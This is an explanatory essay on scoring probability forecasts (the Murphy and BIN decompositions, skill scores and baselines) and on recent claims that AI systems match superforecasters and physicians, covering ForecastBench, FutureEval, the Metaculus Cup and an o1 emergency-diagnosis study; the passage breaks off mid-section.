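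Here b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which depends only on the test, and Σ w_k (q_k − b)² is the resolution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gets the same result from the law of total variance, under which the variance of the outcomes is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them.

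Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between scores. The evaluator scores the judge's probabilities as stated, then recalibrates them by replacing each with the frequency observed in its group, and scores them again. The improvement is the reliability term. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated probabilities score than the constant base rate. This version also works for the log score.

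### How a constant answer beats people who read the scans

The scan readers in the opening example flagged 215 of 1,000 patients, 80 of them correctly, and missed 20. Suppose they give each flagged patient a 70% chance and everyone else a 1% chance. Their Brier score is:

(80 × 0.3² + 135 × 0.7² + 20 × 0.99² + 765 × 0.01²) / 1,000 = 0.0930

A judge who says 10% for everyone scores 0.0900, which is better.

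| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Readers, saying 70% and 1% | 0.0233 | 0.0203 | 0.0900 | 0.0930 | 0.291 |
| Readers, recalibrated to 37.2% and 2.5% | 0 | 0.0203 | 0.0900 | 0.0697 | 0.235 |

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the patients have the condition, but it has no resolution. The readers found real differences between patients but overstated them. After recalibration, they still flag the same 215 people, and they score much better than the constant judge.

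One overconfident habit can make an otherwise accurate forecaster score worse than the base rate. Siegert's 2013 paper constructs a forecaster who states the exact probability five times out of six, but says 100% whenever the true probability is 55%. The forecaster's reliability term (0.034) exceeds the resolution term (0.029), so always answering 30%, the base rate, would score better.

The readers had a better log score than the constant judge even before recalibration. But if they had said 0.1% instead of 1% for the patients they did not flag, their log score would have been 0.330, worse than the constant judge's, while their Brier score would have barely changed. Two proper scores can therefore rank the same judges differently, so an evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

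Good calibration alone is no evidence that a judge read the case. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 language models on scenarios that stated the base rate, and every model repeated it exactly. When the models had to infer a probability, all 16 showed a significant bias, 14 of them toward optimism. They would all have appeared unbiased if tested only on scenarios that stated the base rate.

A good Brier score can also come from a habit of giving low probabilities. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that the simplest prompt beat more elaborate ones on events that mostly did not happen. The probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but when the model was asked about both, they added up to well below 1. The simplest prompt had scored well because the model gave low probabilities whatever the question, and most of the answers were "no".

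### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because their uncertainty differs. A constant answer earns 0.09 when the base rate is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%. A rescaled Brier score, such as the index that ForecastBench publishes, does not by itself remove this difference. A skill score instead measures improvement over a named baseline:

skill = 1 − (judge's score / baseline's score)

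When the baseline is the test's base rate, the Brier skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses this form. The readers' skill is −3% with their stated probabilities and 23% after recalibration.

A skill score can change a lot with the baseline. Siegert analyzed forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe, using a score for continuous quantities that is related to the Brier score. The forecasts had a skill of about 36% against a baseline that always gives the historical distribution. But the temperatures had been rising, so Siegert also fitted a baseline that predicts each summer from the one before. The skill was 23% against that baseline. He recommends using as the baseline whatever forecast people would use if they did not have the one being tested.

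For a judge of individual cases, the fallback is often the base rate of the case's reference class. The judge who knew only each patient's ward could say 40% for the first ward and 2% for the second. He would be perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.036 and a skill of 22%, without having looked at a scan. If the evaluator groups cases by both class and stated probability, the resolution splits into two sums:

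resolution = Σ (class base rate − overall base rate)² + Σ (group's frequency − class base rate)²

where each sum is weighted by the share of cases. All of the ward judge's resolution is in the first sum. The second is resolution within reference classes, and a judge can earn it only by separating patients from the same ward. Like matching, this works only for classes that the evaluator has recorded.

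Resolution also does not measure direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that is wrong every time has the highest possible resolution, because its answers separate the two outcomes perfectly. Evaluators should therefore check that the event happens more often when the judge gives it a higher probability.

### Recalibrating both sides

Developers can adjust a model's probabilities using thousands of past outcomes, while doctors usually state theirs without this help. Suppose a model flags the same 215 patients as the readers, but its developers have tuned its probabilities to 37.2% for flagged patients and 2.5% for the rest. Its Brier score is 25% lower than the readers', even though it has found nothing in the scans that they missed.

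To compare how well the two sides read the evidence, an evaluator can recalibrate both. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and c, to past cases:

new log odds = a + c × stated log odds

For the readers, a is −1.01 and c is 0.57. The negative a lowers all their probabilities, and the c below 1 makes them less extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) applied this kind of adjustment to its AI system and to a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and plotted their scores over a range of coefficients.

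The evaluator must fit the adjustment on some cases and score it on others, for example by fitting on half of the cases, scoring on the other half, and then swapping the halves. Siegert shows that replacing stated probabilities with the observed frequencies from the same cases never makes the Brier score worse, and never leaves it worse than the base rate's, so even a judge who guesses at random would seem to have some skill.

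Each judge needs its own recalibration. In *OptimismBench*, differences between models accounted for 35% of the variation in bias, and differences between subject areas for only 4%. Recalibrated scores give a fairer comparison of how well each judge tells cases apart. The scores before recalibration also matter because they measure how useful the stated numbers are, and a patient who hears "70%" may act on it.

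### Better information or greater consistency

Low resolution can mean that a judge knows little, or knows a lot but uses that knowledge erratically. Satopää and colleagues developed the bias–information–noise (BIN) model to separate these two cases. They introduce it with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads, which is 25% before anyone has information about the tosses.

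One forecaster hears the result of the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another hears the results of the first toss and an unrelated toss, and mistakenly thinks these are the two that count. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

| Forecaster | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Hears the first toss | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1250 |
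| Hears the first toss and an unrelated one | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |

Information in this example is the covariance between the forecasts and the outcomes, and noise is whatever variance the forecasts have beyond that. The scores follow from a rearranged version of a breakdown that Yates published in 1982:

Brier score = uncertainty − information + noise + bias²

where bias is the average forecast minus the base rate, which is zero for all three forecasters. The noisy forecaster knows as much about the coin as the one who heard only the first toss, yet she does worse than someone who always says 25%. Murphy's resolution would be 0.0625 for the forecaster without noise and 0.021 for her, so she would look as if she knew less. Recalibration would improve her score only to 0.167, because it can't tell her which toss to ignore.

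The full model assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals is positive, and that each forecaster forms an impression of that sum. It uses these impressions rather than using probabilities directly because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which ties bias and noise together. Bias is how far the impressions are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely they follow the true sum, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and noise is the variation in them that is unrelated to that sum. Researchers can estimate all three from many people's forecasts of many events.

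Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the 2011–2015 intelligence tournament, in which thousands of people forecast events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. Each year, the organizers named the top 2% as superforecasters. The comparison below uses forecasts on 140 questions 30 days before the answers were known.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement |
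|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

Each share is a fraction of the improvement that the model estimates. The researchers averaged over every order in which the three changes could happen, because the effect of each depends on the others. They conclude that superforecasters succeed more by reducing random error than by interpreting the news unusually well.

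The tournament also tested a short course that taught people to consider reference classes and avoid base-rate neglect. The course lowered the Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19. In the model, nearly all of this gain came from less noise and none from better information, although the course was designed to reduce bias.

Software can easily reduce noise by answering the same question many times and averaging the answers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A model that averages 20 answers may therefore beat a single expert even if it has no information the expert lacks. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model with the average of several experts' forecasts.

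In the BIN model, noise includes any reaction to something irrelevant, even if the judge reacts the same way every time, as the forecaster with the unrelated toss did. To measure inconsistency, an evaluator has to ask the same judge the same question more than once. Information includes knowledge of the group. The model uses a single base rate for all events, so the judge who knows only the ward would score above zero on information. To measure the use of case evidence, an evaluator should fit the model within each reference class or compare the result with a no-evidence baseline.

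The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own noise. Someone who knows her impressions are unreliable and moves her forecasts toward the base rate will look less noisy and less informed than she is.

### Two language models with the same score

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the BIN model to language models. The researchers trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper scoring rule to reward each copy. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions, five times each. Always forecasting the base rate of those questions, 28.5%, would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

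The original model scored 0.186. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score nearly tied, at 0.1648 and 0.1653. But the Brier-trained copy had gained more information than most of the other copies and had reduced its noise very little, while the log-trained copy's gain came much more from reduced noise. This difference persisted when the researchers retrained both copies with new random seeds.

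The result covers one model and one set of questions, and Turtel and colleagues leave the comparison with human forecasters to future work. The result still shows that two models with nearly equal scores can suit different uses. The Brier-trained copy would benefit more from averaging several answers, and the log-trained copy is safer for someone who will ask only once.

### Knowing which experiments one can predict

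Accuracy can hide a similar difference between models and people. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models and a group of scientists to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the scientists about 20%.

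On accuracy alone, the best models were ahead. Gemini 3 Pro came first on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25.3% accuracy. The leaderboard gives a margin of 1.9 points, but the paper's margins cover only variation between three runs. With 405 questions, sampling error adds about four points either way. Random guessing on the 40% of questions that were multiple choice, with three or four options each, would score roughly 10% to 13% on the whole test.

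The scientists and the models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The scientists' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% at every rating.

Suppose a scientist rates a fifth of the questions as feasible and gets 80% of those and 5% of the rest right. Her overall accuracy is 20%, the same as a model that is right 20% of the time at every rating. If both give well-calibrated probabilities that their answers are correct, the model assigns 20% every time and has a Brier score of 0.16, while the scientist assigns 80% or 5% and scores 0.07. A laboratory could skip some experiments on her advice, but it couldn't tell which of the model's predictions to trust.

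The scientists could have achieved some of this just by knowing that some fields are harder. But they got 9% right in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics, differences far too small to explain a range from 5% to 80%. They must have noticed something about the individual questions, or at least about much narrower groups of them. Their ratings were also better than the models' own ratings at predicting which questions the models would get right.

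The 80% figure may be based on few answers. The scientists got only about 20% right overall, so at most about a fifth of their answers were in the top group, assuming they got at least 5% right in every other group. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge their own predictions better.

### Where the breakdown misleads

Murphy's breakdown groups cases that have the same stated probability. If a judge gives 1,000 patients 1,000 different probabilities at random, each group contains one patient and has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%, so the judge appears to have perfect resolution. Evaluators avoid this by putting similar probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but the results depend on the bins they choose. Siegert notes that with binning, the three parts may no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

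*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes CORP, an alternative that does not require arbitrary bins. CORP merges neighboring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. This also solves the problem of direction, because a judge who is always wrong ends up with a single group and no resolution.

Small samples inflate both reliability and resolution, because chance makes the observed frequencies vary. Siegert simulated 250 forecasts at a time from the overconfident forecaster described above. The standard method overestimated resolution by 11% on average, and its error in a typical simulation was almost a third. Corrections exist for the average error but not for the scatter. To estimate how much resolution chance alone produces, an evaluator can shuffle the judge's probabilities among the cases and repeat the calculation.

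Calibration is hard to check when outcomes are rare. If a judge gives each of 300 patients a 1% chance of being ill and none of them is, the true rate could easily be 0.1%, but a true rate of 1% would still produce no illness 5% of the time. A doctor deciding whom to send home may need to know which rate is right, and she can't learn that from a calibration test of ordinary size.

Near-certain questions can dominate a score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 forecasting questions concern events with a 1% chance and the other 200 are toss-ups. A forecaster who says 1% for the near-certain questions and 50% for the toss-ups has a skill of 40% against the overall base rate, just for recognizing which questions are easy. The easy questions also shrink the differences between forecasters, since everyone gets nearly the same score on them. An evaluator can report a separate score for questions on which a baseline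 gives a probability between, say, 10% and 90%. The evaluator has to use the baseline to select these questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the experts' Brier scores on 157 questions had a mean of 0.157 but a median of 0.0225, so a minority of bad misses made up most of the mean. The paper compares that median with OpenAI o3's score of 0.135 and concludes that the experts were far better. If o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the comparable figure for the experts is 0.157, and o3 was slightly ahead. The median is also not a proper score, since someone who says 0% every time on a test with a 10% base rate gets a median Brier score of zero.

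## Forecasting: the claim of parity with superforecasters

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly announced that AI forecasts about as well as people. In February 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al.) described a system that searched for news and combined several answers. Its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for crowds of human forecasters (lower is better). That September, the Center for AI Safety called its own system "superhuman". On 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the system was right 87.7% of the time and the site's crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

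FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, published a rebuttal the same month. It argued that search results can leak the answers in backtests like these, and that the comparisons didn't support the claim of "superhuman" forecasting. It also disclosed that it had a conflict of interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if a language model with a search engine and a few instructions could already outforecast people. FutureSearch still makes specialized forecasting systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Its commercial interest doesn't make the objection wrong, and Paleka and colleagues later documented leaks of the same kind.

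### The report of July 2026

ForecastBench asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. It puts 500 new yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and the institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster". In autumn 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and projected that models would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

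The institute announced parity four months before that date. The blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten in early July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute responded with its own figures in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

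For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's entry. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, 14% of the time. None of the gaps is therefore good evidence of a real difference.

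But a small enough test would make almost any two forecasters indistinguishable, so failing to find a difference does not establish parity. To establish it, an evaluator has to name beforehand the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that gap. The institute is cautious, saying that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than they fit an AI lead and that results may shift as more questions resolve.

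The comparison also spans two years, since 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and today's systems answer different ones. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The human benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts for each question, which is harder to beat than the median superforecaster's own score.

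By October, superforecasters and the best AI had almost identical scores on ForecastBench's index, at 68.9 and 68.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Ordinary people averaged 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts. It appears to have published no results from that round by early December, so the claim of parity still rests on the 2024 forecasts.

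### Questions that reward looking up the record

Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. Without any news from the Philippines, a program could answer with the percentage of past months in which the country had more riots than its average for the year before. That percentage is a base rate, with the country's own past as the reference class.

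The institute thinks these questions may favor language models, which are good at looking up large amounts of data and establishing base rates. AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May 2026. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions. This advantage is real and useful, but an evaluator would have to enter the simple counting program in the same competition to find out how much of it comes from anything besides base rates.

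The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025. These questions often require judgment about one-off events with no obvious reference class, so the institute considers them in some ways a better test of human-like skill. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

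The division isn't strict. The institute's own examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that climate records would help with the first and sports databases with the second.

### The score for repeating the price

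Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see a market price with each market question. If traders put the chance of a ceasefire at 10%, the forecaster starts from 10%. This price is an unusually good prior because traders have already read the news and bet on it. A forecaster who changes 10% to 12% has added evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, yet gets nearly all the credit for the market's accuracy. The forecast does reflect case evidence, but evidence gathered mostly by the traders.

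*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by only repeating the market price. It uses 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 11, 2026.

ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own squared error on the day that forecasts are due. It subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error, averages the differences, and adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769. The index is then:

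index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, or 75.6 on the index. The superforecasters' skill score was 17% with the market as the baseline.

The price entrants see is ten days older than the one used for scoring, and less accurate by 0.0076. An entrant who repeated the older price would therefore have an adjusted Brier score of about 0.0845 and an index of 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line.

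| Forecaster, market questions only | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price that entrants see | 70.93 |
| Repeats the price from the day forecasts are due | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models that ForecastBench runs twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Having the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs. Without it, they barely beat a forecaster who always says 50%. When they had the price, they changed it and scored worse than if they had copied it exactly.

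A score of 68.1 looks less respectable when compared with the copier line. But the 51.5 is weak evidence about systems like Cassi's, because the baseline models had no access to news and had to answer questions about current events from memory.

### 527 tests at once

Cassi finished 5.67 points above the line, and the superforecasters finished 4.67 points above it. To test whether such leads could be luck, Dominus repeatedly resampled each entry's questions and recalculated its score. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

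Dominus estimated that, among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, luck alone would make about two appear to beat it. Two did: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). An entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to stand out after correcting for all 527 entries.

The superforecasters also fail that test, so the result gives no reason to think that human experts beat the market while AI systems only follow it.

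Dominus argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters should not be corrected for all 527 tests, because other people had named both weeks before the analysis. Correcting for only two tests would leave Cassi's edge significant and the superforecasters' borderline. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, than for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it already ranked first among hundreds of entries, and many of the forecasts that put it there are probably also in Dominus's data. An evaluator could avoid this problem by testing Cassi only on questions that resolved after the July report.

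Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were given, but the test compares them with the newer price, which is harder to beat. Against the older price they were given, 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored above the copier line, before any adjustment for luck.

On market questions, Cassi's 95% interval, converted to the index, runs from about 73 to 81 and the superforecasters' from about 73 to 80, so either could be several points better than the other.

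These index values also aren't comparable across dates. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and the outcomes of their questions hardly changed. Everyone's index fell because the newer questions in the pool were harder for the market.

### What a resemblance to the price cannot prove

The institute itself discovered that some models were copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the market price. They concluded that copying works because markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about a model's own ability.

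The evidence for the newest systems is less direct. Among the leading entries Dominus examined, one anonymous system's forecasts were within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying. The comparison uses a later price that was not in the prompts, and outside entrants don't publish what their systems saw. A system could have adjusted an earlier price, looked up the later one or arrived at a similar number independently.

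It would also be unsurprising for independent forecasts to agree, because half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. One was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Any competent forecaster would give that a probability close to the market's, and two people who answered a set of similar questions without seeing each other's answers would produce highly correlated forecasts.

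The human forecasters also saw the market price, which came with all 90 of their market questions. Some used it openly. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison was fair in this respect because both sides started with the same prior, but neither side's score measures how well it could have forecast without the price.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has an obvious financial interest in the dispute, because customers who think software forecasts equally well have less reason to pay for its superforecasters. It objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better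 than individuals.

The point about teams is sound. Parity with the median of 39 people who each answered once is not parity with the best forecasts people can produce. The point about age is harder to assess. The superforecasters competed against the market of their own time, so missing two years of news did not put them at a disadvantage. Dominus also checked whether they had been given an unusual mix of near-certain and uncertain market questions, but correcting for this moved their adjusted Brier score by only 0.0006. However, the adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. The old human lead would overstate how well the same people would do today if prices have since become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, and understate it if prices have become less accurate.

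Some superforecasters had doubted the benchmark before AI caught up. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought that beating it wouldn't mean much. One pointed out that new systems enter every two weeks, so eventually a system would pass the mark by chance. Dominus corrected for 527 tests because of the same problem.

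Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system only matched the market and, according to the system's own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. Before a rate cut in September 2025, they kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

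There are only about eight such decisions a year, so the sample is tiny. The example of the cut is also weak evidence of insight, because someone who exaggerates a likely outcome to 100% will usually beat an honest forecaster on any single question. The system's explanations are more informative, though a model's account of its reasoning may not match what determined its answer.

### Professionals against bots

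Metaculus runs a live contest, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, competes against a team of ten bots. The spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 questions, of which the Pros answered 99. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so the bots' luck in qualifying could not carry over into the comparison. It also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

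For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the Pros gave it about 73%. The figures below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, except for the last row, which comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

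| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to giving 60.2% where the bots gave 60%. The bots had closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year. The summer result is compatible with a modest advantage for either side, so it is better evidence that the bots and the Pros are close than that they are equal.

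Individual bots did worse than the bot team. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Pooling forecasts helped only when the pool was limited to good bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

In the spring, the bots also did worse against the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) than on numerical ones, where they were ahead by 3.47. This would fit the idea that models are best where they can draw on long data series. But there were only 21 continuous numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the difference.

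FutureEval is better evidence than ForecastBench that current systems can match current human experts, because it needs no adjustment for differences between questions. But it doesn't show how the bots reach their forecasts. Metaculus's own bots receive a news summary and an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. A model that followed this instruction and ignored the news would give sensible base rates. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, but a bot that searches the web may find a prediction market on the same event. Bastani and colleagues raise this possibility for ForecastBench too.

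### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have also begun to win open tournaments. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, during the summer Cup, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported the first AI victory in the Cup, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) noted that AI systems finished first and second.

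The best AI systems were among the strongest entrants, but the result is weak evidence that they are better than the best people. Five of the ten leaders in August were AI systems. If all ten had been equally good, there would have been a 22% chance of AI systems taking both of the top two places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The next Cup ends on January 1, 2027.

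He thinks the systems' main advantage is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis, which people usually don't have time to do. He also describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. If such documents changed its forecasts, the agent was using case evidence. But we can't tell how often that happens from two anecdotes by someone connected to the company.

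### Taking the price away

The evidence supports the claim that the best specialized systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on short-term public questions. It doesn't establish that they are superhuman, or that they would match superforecasters without seeing a market price. In November, researchers told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. He adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

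An evaluator could test whether a system follows the market price or judges independently by changing only the price it is given. Each system would answer the same live question in separate sessions, once without a price, once with the real price and once with a false one. It would need access to the same news each time, with prediction markets and reports of their odds blocked.

Suppose the real market price is 20% and the false one is 40%, a difference of 0.98 in log odds. One system answers 22% when shown the real price and 41% when shown the false one, so its forecast moves by 92% of that difference. Another answers 30% and 33%, a move of 14%. The first system depends on the price far more than the second. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a market price is good evidence and deserves some weight.

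The answers without a price show what the system can do alone. The evaluator would compare them with forecasts from superforecasters who answered the same questions at the same time, also without a price. The institute could collect these forecasts in a new human round by randomly choosing which superforecasters see prices. People can't forget a price they have seen, so each person would have to answer a given question either with the price or without it, but not both.

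A system that matched superforecasters under those conditions would have shown that it doesn't need the market, but it might still be relying on base rates. To check, the evaluator could withhold the news as well and compare the system with a program that uses only the history of similar events. The comparison would be limited to questions on which that program gives a probability between 10% and 90%. If the system's lead over the program disappeared without the news, the lead must have come from the news.

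## Medical diagnosis: the claim of outperforming physicians

Researchers have claimed superhuman performance in medicine, as they have in forecasting. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The revised title and abstract no longer use the word "superhuman".

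Five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians' results from earlier studies. In the sixth, the model and two physicians read the records of the same real patients.

### The emergency department comparison

Brodeur and colleagues took a random sample of patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two senior internists read the same written records and listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency physician's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A list counted as correct if any entry matched the final diagnosis or came very close.

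| Correct lists, 76 patients | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked well. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The records were private hospital files, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

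This is good evidence that o1 wrote better lists at triage than these two physicians. But two internists are a small sample, and neither was an emergency specialist. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgently to treat patients and where to send them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects that the press release said the model had beaten doctors at "emergency room decisions", when the task was to write a second opinion.

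### Why the lead was largest at triage

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, when the files were longer, its lead had shrunk to 2 and 9. If o1 were better at reading evidence, we might expect its lead to grow with more information, but it also had fewer missed diagnoses left to correct. Its misses fell by 44% between triage and admission, from 25 to 14, while the physicians' fell by 53% and 39%. By this measure, o1 gained about as much from the extra information as they did.

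The later files also contained other doctors' conclusions. According to the methods section of the 2024 version, the admission file included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. Anyone who copied the diagnosis from it would probably have scored well, much as a forecaster can by repeating the market price. Even the triage file included a "presumptive diagnosis". An evaluator could find out how much these entries helped by scoring them as answers in their own right, but Brodeur and colleagues report no such baseline.

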